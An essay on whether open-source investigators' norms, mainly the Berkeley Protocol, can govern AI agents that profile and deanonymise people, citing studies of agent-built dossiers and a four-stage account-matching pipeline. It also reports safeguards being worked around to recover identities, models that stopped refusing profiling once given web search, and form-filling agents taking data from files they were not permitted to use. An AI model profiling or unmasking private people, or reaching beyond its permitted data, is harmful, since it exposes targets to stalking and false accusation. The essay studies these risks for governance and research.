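# What open-source investigators' norms offer for governing AI-automated investigation

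## What is open-source investigation, and what has kept it in check?

An open-source investigation is a systematic inquiry that relies wholly or partly on information anyone can lawfully obtain. Many practitioners call it OSINT, short for open-source intelligence. Their material includes social media posts, photographs, videos, company records, maps, flight data, satellite images and published government documents. They use it to establish who did something, where and when, often while working from another country.

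The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) counts information as open if any member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorised access. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center wrote the protocol because the field had no common standard. Its definition includes websites where anyone may register, commercial databases that sell to anyone, and files that a government agency must release to anyone who makes a freedom-of-information request. It excludes databases reserved for police or licensed private investigators, and anything an investigator learns by messaging a stranger. Hacked and leaked files technically count as open once they are on the public web, though law or ethics may rule out some uses of them. Because the definition covers only how an investigator gets information, information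 can be open even if the person it concerns never agreed to its release.

Open-source investigation is older than the internet. During the Second World War, British and American monitoring services listened to foreign radio broadcasts for signs of enemy activity, as the historian Andrew Hammond notes in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Spy*. Intelligence agencies and police forces still do this work, but now many others do too. Human rights researchers and UN commissions of inquiry depend on it because they often arrive long after the events, cannot enter the country, or have no police powers there. Journalists and investigative collectives such as Bellingcat also use it. Private investigators and corporate analysts use it to look into white-collar crime or prospective business partners. Volunteers in an online community called Sedition Hunters helped the FBI and the Capitol Police identify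 participants in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. People also do it casually, for example by running a date's profile picture through an image search.

These groups have different purposes and answer to different people, but they use one another's findings. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open-source material alongside first-hand accounts. It had instructions to hand its material to a new body with a judicial mandate, and the Gambia relied on the mission's reports when it brought a genocide case against Myanmar before the International Court of Justice. Material saved for one purpose may later become evidence in a trial that nobody had planned.

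### From a video to a finding

In an invented case, a forty-second video appears on a messaging channel one afternoon. It shows smoke over a market street, people running, and a man in uniform at the edge of the frame. The caption attributes the scene to an air strike that morning, and a researcher at a human rights group wants to know whether that is true.

The researcher starts with a plan and several rival explanations: an air strike, artillery fire, a gas explosion, or an old clip from another war with a new caption. Considering all of them for a while guards against finding only what one expects. In the online inquiry that follows, the researcher searches in two languages and with more than one search engine, since different engines return different results for the same query, and finds a second video from a rooftop, a hospital's post about casualties and a recent satellite image of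 the town.

The researcher first makes a quick preliminary assessment of whether each item bears on the question, looks credible enough to keep, and is likely to disappear. The researcher then collects the items that pass, saving each video with its web address, the account name and the time of capture. Preservation means storing an unaltered copy with a log of everyone who handles it, because platforms delete footage that breaks their terms of service and a court will want to know that nobody edited the file.

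The researcher then turns to verification, which means testing whether a source, an item and the claim drawn from it are what they seem. The researcher finds no earlier copy of the clip, and the account has posted from the same town for years. A minaret and a row of shopfronts match the satellite image, the shadows fit late morning, and the rooftop video shows the same smoke from the other side. The next step is analysis, in which the researcher compares this evidence with the rival explanations. The sound of an aircraft on both videos and the shape of the crater count against gas and artillery, but nothing shows whose aircraft it was.

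So the group publishes only the finding that an explosion consistent with an air strike hit the street within a certain span of hours, and says it could not establish who was responsible. It explains its method, blurs the faces and leaves out the name of the person who filmed.

The investigation could have gone further. A face search on the man in uniform might have returned a profile that resembled him. That would have been a lead, an unconfirmed result that justifies more checking but not an accusation. With more effort, the researcher might have identified the person who filmed the video, and then their employer, relatives and home street, all from public pages. The techniques used to locate the market can also locate a witness, and the researcher's reasons for not using them that way were not technical.

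### Four restraints

One reason is law. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center warn investigators that collecting public information can still intrude on privacy, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects against arbitrary or unlawful interference. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified and legitimate purposes, must limit the data to what those purposes require, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as they require. Some countries require additional permission to monitor a person online persistently. But the rules differ between countries, and the investigator, the witness and the server may be in three different ones. Enforcement also tends to depend on somebody noticing a violation, and people who don't know that a stranger has compiled a file on them will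 not complain to a regulator.

Professional rules are stricter than the law. The Berkeley Protocol calls for trained investigators who document every step and know they may be questioned in court about their methods. Judges give such rules some force, because prosecutors must typically show that an item is authentic and account for everyone who has held it, and careless handling can make it worthless as evidence. But this mainly constrains people who want something a court or an employer can refuse them. Community groups and independent researchers are often the first to publish, and no body licenses them or can bar them from investigating. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center offer them the protocol as useful reading.

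Fear of losing their reputation restrains some investigators whom the rules don't reach. A named reporter or a known group that accuses the wrong person stands to lose readers, sources and funders, which encourages caution before publication even without a regulator. Someone using a throwaway account, however, has little reputation to lose. Errors also damage a reputation only if they become public, so someone who compiles a dossier (a report on one individual, drawn from many sources) and keeps it private, or uses it to find a person's home, risks no public embarrassment.

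The remaining restraint is the skill and time that an investigation requires. Sarah Cammarata, a corporate intelligence analyst, told Communications of the ACM that collecting the data for one investigation can take days or weeks. Kurt Luther, who directs a research group on crowdsourced investigation at Virginia Tech, described the traditional work as tedious. Nobody designed this restraint, and it works without enforcement or good faith. The other three restraints barely affect a jealous former partner who ignores the law, belongs to no profession and works under a false name. But the prospect of thirty evenings of dull, uncertain searching, with skills most people never learn, very often deterred such a person.

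This protection was crude. It held back worthy inquiries along with malicious ones, so a small rights group with one researcher had to choose one video out of hundreds. It also did little for people whom someone was determined to find, such as a dissident pursued by a government. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation." They add that data brokers, facial-search services and skilled investigators had already weakened this protection.

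### Practical obscurity and the mosaic effect

"Practical obscurity" is lawyers' term for the privacy people have because public facts about them are scattered and take time and money to gather. The phrase comes from a dispute over a "rap sheet", the FBI's compiled record of one person's criminal history. Journalists had asked for the rap sheets of several brothers named Medico. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gave the case its name, the FBI released the dead brothers' files but withheld the file of Charles, the last one living. The journalists could point out that arrests and convictions are often already public in police blotters and court files.

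On March 22, 1989, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the government. The U.S. Department of Justice called the ruling a strikingly broad victory in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989). According to the department's guidance on the ruling, the justices treated the rap sheet as a compilation of otherwise hard-to-obtain information and found a strong privacy interest in keeping such a compilation from disclosure.

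Pieces of public information that are harmless alone can become revealing when combined, which is known as the mosaic effect. The idea comes from intelligence work, where analysts assemble scraps of little individual value into something significant. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center apply it to data sets with the names removed, where enough overlap between sets can let someone work out whom a record describes. In the invented case, a first name on one site, a view from a balcony on another and a sports club's team list on a third might mean nothing separately, but together they could lead a stranger to the person who filmed the attack. Compiling public information can therefore cause harm that no single piece could, and for a long time the main obstacle was the labour involved.

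The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of forced property sales over social security debts, one of which concerned Mario Costeja González, and the notices later went online. In 2009 he asked the newspaper to remove them because the matter was long settled. The newspaper refused, saying it had published them lawfully, according to the identically titled case summary by Inimõiguste giid, an Estonian human rights guide. He then turned to Google, and in 2010 to the Spanish data protection agency.

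The Court found that a search on a person's name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person's life, made of pieces that could not otherwise have been connected, or only with great difficulty. It held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a name even where the page itself is lawful. The individual's rights prevail as a rule, except where the person's role in public life gives the public a stronger interest (Margoni, 2014, *Court of Justice of the European Union*). Removing the link from the name search meant that learning about the debt once again took some work, but the Court did not order anyone to destroy the debt notice, and a reader who knew where to look could still find it.

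In the United States the same reasoning entered the law on police searches. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the traditional view was that watching someone in public is not a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), which concerned a GPS tracker on a car, five justices agreed that this kind of tracking intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though every journey had taken place in public. They reasoned that before the digital age, following a suspect for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could fairly assume that nobody was doing it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court applied that reasoning to seven days of mobile phone location records, observing that phone tracking is "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" (quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy). Lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for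 the underlying idea that long-term aggregation can itself be a search, even if no single observation would be.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since gone beyond that theory for phone location data. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held six to three that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of a person's location history from Google. The government had argued that such a short window reveals little. The majority replied that one visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal, and that a short extract is little comfort when officials can pick it from a database that covers everything. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the period was brief, that the place was a credit union open to the public, and that users had switched on the tracking themselves.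 The majority's argument is stronger, at least on duration, because the number of hours police request is the wrong measure when a company has already aggregated the data.

None of these rulings stops a private person from visiting a hundred public pages and writing down what they contain. The 1989 decision concerns what a government agency must hand over, and *Google Spain* concerns search engine operators. The Fourth Amendment restrains the state, and even there, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out, *Chatrie* does not settle whether the government may buy comparable data from brokers. Judges had little reason to worry about private individuals doing this kind of research, because hardly anyone would take the trouble.

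The profession's written norms rest on the same assumption. A rule against collecting more than a case needs is easy to keep when every extra item takes an hour. A duty to record each step suits an investigator who takes a few dozen steps a day, and advice to think about the witness suits one who has days to think. Paleka and colleagues now report that AI agents, language models that plan and carry out many steps by themselves using tools such as web search, match professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Because the norms were written for people who were also held back by tedium, it is unclear how much of the restraint came from the norms and how much from the tedium.

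## How much of an investigator's work can AI now do?

The finding that agents match professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost comes from a small study. Paleka and colleagues built an agent and hired three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. They gave the agent and the investigators the same 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, covering family ties, romantic relationships, places of residence and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services, so the study did not test the agent against people working without AI.

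*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that the investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78%, including 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

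The agent reached the investigators' score of 55% for $16, compared with their $284. That is about 18 times cheaper, but the ratio holds only at that score. The agent's first 55 percentage points cost about 29 cents each. The next 23 cost about $2.35 each, which is eight times as much but still less than half the investigators' average of $5.16. The investigators had four hours, and it is unclear what they would have scored with ten, so the agent's 78% is weak evidence that it can get further than a person can.

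Seven people is also a very small sample, and the 88 questions do not enlarge it much, because one finding can determine the answers to several of them. An investigator who identifies the wrong spouse, for example, may get every question about the family wrong. One unusually private volunteer, or one with a very common name, could noticeably shift the average.

The format also favoured the agent, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use offline sources. A phone call to a former neighbour might quickly answer a question that an evening of searching would not. The contest therefore compared the agent with professionals only on the online part of their job.

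*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) also supports this conclusion, though it sets an easier standard. Human experts spent a little over 18 minutes on each target. An agent built on GPT-4o, by then a two-year-old model, found 4.5 times as many facts in about five minutes, with precision close to the experts' but no better. Because 18 minutes is only enough for a quick background check, the result is better evidence about fast searching than about patient investigation.

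### What volunteers found in their own dossiers

In most of Paleka and colleagues' work, the agent had no fixed questions to answer. It received a person's name, with enough detail to tell that person from namesakes, and wrote a dossier on whatever it could find. About 140 volunteers agreed to this. According to Antipov, the agent consulted social media, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. It had no access to closed government or corporate systems. An investigator following the Berkeley Protocol would have stopped to consider whether to use the leaked data.

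The average dossier contained about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10. About 80% saw at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to find, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. Their median estimate of how long a person would need for comparable work was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a human specialist could do it. About 27% rated the potential harm from disclosure as high.

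Some of the findings explain that last figure. For one volunteer, the agent set out the timelines of two relationships that overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this and wrote that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden." Another found their home address in the dossier, though they believed no website recorded it. They seem to have been right, because the agent had inferred the address from an indirect clue. The agent connected a third volunteer to her father, a colonel, although neither of them had ever mentioned the relationship publicly. Other dossiers described a father's unexplained disappearance, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about, and a relative's stay in a psychiatric institution.

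The agent could find the affair and the address without any page stating them, because it inferred them from scattered details. This is the mosaic effect with most of the human labour removed. Such findings are hard to handle under any rule that sorts information into public and private when it is collected, since each item may count as public even if the conclusion does not. People are also limited in how they can protect themselves, because some of the clues came from posts by relatives and acquaintances, which a volunteer cannot delete. Nor could a volunteer consent to the search on behalf of the former partner or the hospitalised relative.

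The average rating of 8.2 is useful evidence because the subjects did the rating, and nobody is better placed to notice false statements about their own lives. But roughly 50 of the 140 volunteers did not complete the exercise, and people who sign up for an AI investigation of themselves may leave more traces online than most. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how the agent would do on someone with a common name who rarely posts anything.

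### The errors

Almost 97% of the readers found at least one error in their dossier. But in a closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, only about 3% of the claims were false, and nobody could confidently call another 2% true or false.

These figures are compatible because a dossier makes so many claims. If a dossier contains 200 claims and each has a 3% chance of being false, six will be false on average, and the chance that all 200 are true is 0.97^200, or about 0.2%. Even with only 115 claims, 97% of dossiers would contain at least one error. Real errors probably come in clusters, which changes the exact numbers, but a low error rate per claim still leaves hardly any dossiers free of mistakes.

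The oddest mistake was that the agent took a Facebook page a family had created for its cat to be the profile of the volunteer's sister. If it had made the same mistake with a stranger's profile, it would have attributed the stranger's job, friends and opinions to the sister, and might have drawn further conclusions from them. Another dossier wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report on the experiment by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the participant said such an accusation could end a career.

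爱范儿 also reports that 13% of the assessed false statements could cause serious harm. At that rate, the six false claims in each person's imagined dossier would include about 0.8 that could cause serious harm. Ten thousand such dossiers would contain some 60,000 false claims, nearly 8,000 of which could cause serious harm. These totals assume 200 claims per dossier and would fall in proportion if the dossiers were shorter.

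It is hard to judge whether 3% is good or bad by the standards of the trade, because researchers have rarely measured how often such systems hallucinate, meaning that they state things that are untrue or that their sources do not support. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one had measured it from start to finish in a system built for open-source investigation. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that nobody could reproduce.

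The contest with the professionals also doesn't show how the agent, which scored 78%, failed on the other 22% of the questions. The kind of failure matters because an investigator who names the wrong woman as a man's mistress harms at least two people, while one who writes "could not establish" harms no one.

### What 10,000 dossiers would cost

Thirty hours at $72 an hour comes to $2,160, which 爱范儿 rounds to $2,200. The table multiplies the costs from both parts of the experiment by 10,000 people.

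| Work | Cost per person | Cost for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals answering set questions, 55% correct | $284 | $2.84 million |
| Agent answering the same questions, 55% correct | $16 | $160,000 |
| Agent answering the same questions, 78% correct | $70 | $700,000 |
| Full dossier by a person (estimated) | about $2,200 | about $22 million |
| Full dossier by the agent | about $100 | about $1 million |

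A mid-sized company, a political campaign or a police department could afford a million dollars. Spending twenty-two million would require a good reason and probably approval from several people. Labour is arguably a bigger obstacle than money. Ten thousand dossiers at 30 hours each take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for about 150 full-time investigators. Somebody has to recruit those people, and any of them might refuse an assignment or talk to a reporter, a risk that whoever is paying can avoid by using an AI agent.

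The dossier comparison is weaker evidence than the contest, though. The 30 hours are the volunteers' guess, and most people have never tried to compile a dossier on anyone. The cost gap also depends on the wage. If someone could find competent researchers at $10 an hour, a human dossier would cost $300, which is three times the agent's cost instead of 22 times.

The $100 also excludes the cost of having a person review the result. Reading 12,800 words takes about an hour, which at the investigators' rate adds $72 to each dossier before any claims are checked. Reading 10,000 dossiers would take 10,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for five people. Once the agent has made searching cheap, human reading becomes a large part of the total cost, so cutting it is an obvious way for an operator to save money.

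The totals hardly matter to someone interested in one person. The prospect of thirty dull evenings used to stop the jealous former partner, and $100 is a much smaller obstacle. Paleka and colleagues did not publish the details of their agent because of the risk of misuse, so nobody can simply download it. But *Profiling for Pennies* used commercial models, and most of them stopped refusing such requests altogether once they had web search.

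### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account or record to a real person, so unlike a dossier, it starts without a name. Three of the profiling study's researchers had worked on this earlier in the year. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested two approaches, one using an agent that searches the open web and the other a fixed procedure for matching accounts against a large set of candidates.

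The fixed procedure has four stages. A language model extracts potentially identifying details from a person's posts, such as their interests or things they let slip. A search then produces a shortlist of candidates, and a model compares the most promising with the original posts. The final step names someone if the match is strong enough and otherwise abstains. Older methods needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, while this one works on ordinary writing. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, and that the difference now is the cost.

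The reported measures are precision, the share of named matches that are correct, and recall, the share of all targets that the system correctly identifies. A system that names people only when it is nearly certain has high precision and lower recall.

The researchers tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, so the correct answers were known. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and asked the agent to work out who each person was. It named 226 people correctly, a recall of 67%, and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). It abstained in nearly all the other cases. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25% to 52% and precision from 72% to 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

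The fixed procedure allowed a stricter test. At 99% precision, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an adapted older method. At the same precision, it correctly matched only 2.8% of users across different Reddit communities about films. People apparently reveal much less about themselves when they discuss films than when they discuss their work.

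The Hacker News result probably overstates how many anonymous people an agent could identify. Lermen and colleagues point out that someone who links a LinkedIn page to a forum account was not trying to hide. For ethical reasons, they did not test the agent on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, but they expect its rate of wrong guesses to be similar on those accounts.

Even at the same rates as in the Hacker News test, the agent's precision can fall sharply, because everyone in the test had a profile to find. Suppose that someone runs the agent on 1,000 accounts and only 100 of the owners have left enough traces under their real names. At the test's rate, the agent would correctly name 67 of them. It guessed wrongly on 25 of 338 accounts in the test, or 7.4%, and the same rate across 1,000 accounts would produce 74 wrong names. More than half of the names it gave would be wrong,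 although its precision in the test was 90%.

A stricter threshold helps a great deal. The same calculation with the fixed procedure's results at 99% precision gives about 45 correct names and five wrong ones. But whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, and someone looking for a person to blame may prefer a longer list of names to a more accurate one.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on people whose names really had been withheld. Anthropic, the AI developer, had used an AI interviewer to ask 125 scientists how they used AI in their work, and had released the transcripts with some details removed. The agent tried to identify only the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers checked the 11 names by hand, judged nine correct, and found that the transcripts contradicted the other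 two. The result is often repeated as at least nine of 125 identified, but that total includes 92 scientists the agent did not try to identify.

The nine people the agent matched are 7% of everyone interviewed and 27% of those it tried to identify. The researchers had no answer key and say they cannot fully verify the matches. Another researcher had earlier recovered six identities from the same transcripts by working around the models' safeguards, but this agent needed no workaround. Either percentage undermines a promise of anonymity. The transcripts contained no usernames, but a description of someone's research was sometimes enough to identify them.

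Location records usually carry no names either. In a 2026 feasibility study, agents received simulated location points at and around people's true home and work addresses, and used public sources to work out whose they were. Without human help, they identified 18 of 43 people (42%), or 72% of the 25 whom the researchers counted as re-identifiable. The sample was small, and points simulated around a real home and workplace are probably easier to interpret than real phone data. But data brokers sell detailed location data, and analysts used to need considerable skill and time to turn it into names. By the study's estimate, agents can now do this in minutes, at a cost of dollars per person.

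### The parts of the job that remain untested

All of these experiments tested whether agents could identify people or find information about them. None tested whether an agent could establish what happened at a particular place and time, as the researcher with the market video had to. The results are good evidence that agents can search for, collect and connect scattered facts about people, but much weaker evidence about the rest of an investigation, which includes weighing rival explanations, preserving evidence so that a court will accept it, and deciding what to leave out.

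Palmieri and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on AI in this field, with plenty of work on collection and analysis but little on verification, reporting or helping people decide what to do with the results. They also found no shared benchmark for comparing systems.

The choice of test also matters, as two experiments in their review of cybersecurity work show. In one, GPT-4o scored 91% on multiple-choice questions, against an average of 72% for 30 human experts. The other had models work as analysts do, sorting through a stream of unstructured material, searching further and writing a report. No model described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept. Models have improved since then, and Paleka and colleagues' agent can write a long report that its subject finds mostly accurate. But a subject's rating of 8.2 doesn't show that an editor or a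 judge would rely on the report.

There is also little evidence on how agents handle deception. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agents for this work only in benign conditions, where nobody tried to mislead them. Paleka and colleagues did run a small test with deception. According to 爱范儿, they planted mild, reversible falsehoods online about one volunteer, including a fictional girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a changed birth year and hometown, and altered internship dates. The agent reported that the target was deliberately practising mild obfuscation. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost by 5%. This suggests that a few false details offer little protection, but it is little evidence of how an agent would cope with a government that fabricates footage, or with someone who plants evidence against an innocent person.

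When asked how AI assistants should respond to requests to profile someone, 42% of the volunteers said the assistants should usually refuse, 14% said the assistants should usually help, and 44% chose neither. The volunteers had agreed to let an AI investigate them, so they may be more relaxed about AI profiling than the general public, though many had also just read something alarming about themselves.

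Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a priority form of misuse and to test models for it before release, as the companies already do for cyberattacks. They also warn in their abstract that without legal limits AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals." Such tests would show how good a new model is at finding people, but they would not settle when it should use that ability, because a rights group tracing the commander behind an air strike and a stalker tracing a former partner need many of the same skills.

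## What does the Berkeley Protocol require when information is collected, and can an AI agent comply?

The Berkeley Protocol is the closest thing open-source investigators have to a common rulebook, though it has no enforcement mechanism. UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center began work on it in 2009 by bringing together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists, and more than 150 consultations followed. The Center and OHCHR released an advance version in 2020 and the final one in 2022. They wrote it for people who investigate war crimes, genocide and other violations of international law, whether for a tribunal, a UN inquiry or a human rights group.

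The Berkeley Protocol contains fourteen principles in three groups. The professional principles are accountability, competence, objectivity, legality and security awareness. The methodological ones are accuracy, data minimisation (collecting only what a stated purpose needs), preservation and security by design. The ethical ones are dignity, humility, inclusivity, independence and transparency. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center left out particular tools and platforms because they expected principles to last longer. That was sensible, but some of the detailed rules still depend on what software could do in 2020.

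The protocol may be revised. In their *Call for Feedback*, UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center and InterJust, working with the UN office, write that generative AI is now part of many investigators' daily work. They ask users where the protocol falls short and where they most need guidance on AI.

### Courts and newsrooms

Some practitioners think the protocol never suited their work. Pérez de Acha (2026), in *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, argues that it suits prosecutors but is of little use to reporters. She is an investigative reporter who taught open-source reporting at Berkeley with Alexa Koenig, one of the protocol's coordinators. She accepts most of the principles but rejects two of them for journalism. She considers chain of custody, the formal record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence, an unreasonable demand on a reporter with a deadline. She also rejects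 data minimisation, arguing that reporters care whether a public post is relevant to the story, not whether collecting it might infringe someone's legal rights.

OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center acknowledge that their requirements may be stricter than those usual in journalism or human rights advocacy. The protocol is closer to Pérez de Acha's position on minimisation than she suggests, because it also permits online collection only when the material is relevant to a particular investigation. They differ over relevant material that the reporter could do without. "Relevant to the story" was a workable limit for a reporter with a six o'clock deadline, who had no time to collect much else. An agent could gather most of what is online about a person before the same deadline, and nearly all of it might be relevant to a profile. Her complaint about paperwork is therefore stronger than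 her complaint about minimisation.

### Planning before the first search

Investigators should begin searching only after they have assessed the threats and risks, studied the digital landscape and written an investigation plan. Studying the landscape means finding out who in a region uses which platforms and who will be missing from the online record. Women who share a male relative's phone, for example, may not discuss sexual violence on it. The plan covers objectives, a timeline, staff roles and documentation, and its template has a place to consider who might have to testify. The risk assessment covers people as well as equipment. Witnesses, victims, bystanders and alleged perpetrators may all need protection, and the possible harms range from physical injury to a damaged reputation.

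An agent could comply with much of this better than people do. Palmieri and colleagues report that agents can formulate targeted collection queries and draft preliminary reports, and writing a plan is similar work. A tired investigator may start searching and fill in the form afterwards, but a developer could prevent an agent from searching until a plan exists and have it compare every new search with that plan. An agent can also run a query through several search engines and in a dozen languages, which helps with the biases the protocol warns about. And it could view violent footage first, which would spare investigators some of the trauma the protocol tells teams to plan for.

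But a plan restrains an investigation only if somebody can reject it. In the hypothetical case of the market video, a manager could refuse to approve a plan to identify the person who filmed the attack. A stalker working alone could complete the same template with nobody to review it. Much of the protocol's security advice is about keeping the subject from noticing the investigation. This is prudent when the subject is an army, but it could also help a stalker investigate a former partner without her knowledge.

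The time spent planning probably mattered too, because while a team spent a day on a plan, someone might ask whether the inquiry was worth doing. An agent can produce the same plan in under a minute, so the user loses that pause unless the developer restores it. The planning rule for agents should therefore also require that, before any search, someone or something other than the requester checks what the plan would reveal about people and is able to stop it.

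### Collecting no more than the purpose needs

In paragraph 31, the Berkeley Protocol adapts the principle of data minimisation from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Investigators should collect and process information only if they can state a purpose that justifies it, the information is necessary for that purpose, and the collection is proportional to their ability to fulfil that purpose. The paragraph favours itemised, manual collection over bulk, automated collection, but allows the latter in some cases.

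One reason for that preference is that a team collecting in bulk may not know what sensitive material it holds, and so may protect it badly. An automated process also may not distinguish private content from evidence. Finally, someone has to store and review everything, and prosecutors may have to disclose it to the defence, so a huge collection can overwhelm the case.

All this assumes that manual collection is selective and automated collection is not. That was a fair description of scrapers, programs that copy large amounts of data from websites. But an agent can collect item by item without a person, examining each one, noting why it matters, and keeping or leaving it before going on to the next. An agent could also make the protocol's preliminary assessment, including whether an item is safe to download and what duties come with holding it, for every one of several thousand items, whereas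 a human team would probably start skipping the checks.

In *Understanding automated OSINT tools*, Dekens (2026) argues against the preference for manual work. He is an open-source investigator who took part for Bellingcat in a 2019 round table that fed into the protocol. He points out that Google is an automated tool, and that manual searching often leaves a mess. Ten people researching the same subject will each save slightly different material, some with the source and time and some without, in bookmarks, spreadsheets and email threads. A purpose-built system can limit access, record each search and the reason for it, and delete material on schedule. He therefore argues that organisations should consider the purpose, the scale, the storage and any monitoring over time, and stop treating automation itself as the problem. He adds that sometimes they should not do the work at all.

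His argument about care is convincing, but manual work also limited how much could be collected. An agent like Paleka and colleagues' could weigh each source separately and still produce a very long dossier, because almost anything is relevant when the goal is to learn about a person. A better rule for agents would drop the word "manual" and state the limits that manual work used to impose: how many people the agent may look into, which questions it may answer about them, how far it may move from the original subject, and how long anyone may keep the results. In the market case, the plan might let the agent examine accounts that posted footage of the street, but not the account holders' relatives.

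An agent would still have to judge what is necessary, and there is some evidence that models do this badly. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) is about the details users put in their own prompts. It found that more capable models could manage with less personal information, but even frontier models had difficulty predicting the minimum a task required. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives some reasons why minimisation is harder for agents than for conventional software. A request in ordinary language doesn't specify which data it needs, material from one step can stay in the model's working context during the next, and developers may grant an agent broad access because they don't know in advance what it will need. An investigation has all of these difficulties, since nobody knows at the start which facts will matter.

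*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents that filled in web forms for a user. When the permitted sources lacked an answer, the agents tended to take it from other files they could access. Telling them to use only permitted sources helped partly, but a separate check just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures. An investigator's agent will also often find that information is missing, even though most investigations don't involve filling in forms about oneself. A limit checked by something outside the agent is probably safer than one that is only written in the agent's instructions.

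Many people begin searching without a stated purpose. An agent can insist on one before it starts, but it usually can't tell whether the stated purpose is the real one. A UN inquiry has a published mandate, whereas a user who claims to be checking a prospective tenant may be looking for a former wife.

### The opposite danger

Paragraph 32 of the Berkeley Protocol, on preservation, warns that collecting too little is as serious a mistake as collecting too much. Evidence not saved in time may be lost for good. The Protocol acknowledges that investigators may collect too much early on, when they can't yet judge what is relevant.

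The conflict is sharper when the material concerns a person than when it concerns an event. The researcher with the market video could save every clip of the street that day without learning much about anyone's private life. But lawyers distinguish evidence that a crime took place from linkage evidence, which connects the crime to whoever was responsible, and a commander's personal online account may provide linkage evidence. Even the recommended way to save a video can include recording the uploader's username, real name and biography if they help explain the video.

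An agent can help teams ease this conflict, but not remove it. It can save fragile items immediately, store them where no analyst can browse them, and delete those that turn out to be irrelevant on a date set in advance. People rarely get around to deleting them. But a rule that lets an agent save anything that might one day matter could justify saving everything, so this exception should cover only items that are likely to disappear and are relevant to the event in the plan.

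### Legality and persistent monitoring

Paragraph 28 requires investigators to comply with the applicable law and to know enough of it to do so. They must also consider what privacy a person could reasonably expect in a given online space. An agent can quickly look up the data protection rules of many countries, but which rules apply depends partly on who the investigator and the target are and what the investigation is for. The agent may not know any of these for certain.

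The paragraph also warns about the mosaic effect, in which pages that are each lawful to read reveal private facts when combined. Since agents can infer such facts, the legality rule needs to cover what they infer as well as what they collect.

Paragraph 28 also singles out persistent monitoring, which requires extra permission in some countries. A team should record why it is monitoring each website or account, who is in charge, who does the monitoring and how often. A person who checks 40 accounts twice a day, at three minutes each, spends four hours a day doing so, which gave teams a practical reason to keep the list short. An agent can check 4,000 accounts on one standing instruction, which the user may later forget.

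An AI agent can also keep a better list of who is being monitored than people do, with a reason beside every name and a date on which monitoring stops unless someone renews it. But it can't give permission for the monitoring. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), an exploratory case study, included simulated monitoring of activists among its requests for individual targeting. When another prompt asked about classifying people's politics in bulk, ChatGPT outlined an approach and then declined to write a working program. A refusal at that point comes after much of the help has been given, and it doesn't establish whether the person asking has any authority to classify people this way.

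### What agents did on public-data websites

The protocol's rule on access is simpler. It forbids getting in without authorisation, for example by using a leaked password or deceiving someone. Breaking a website's terms of service is less clear-cut. It is a breach of contract, but whether it is illegal depends on the country, and the usual penalty is losing an account. Pérez de Acha also rules out unauthorised access. Her first rule for reporters is "We don't hack", and it applies even if someone has left a system unsecured.

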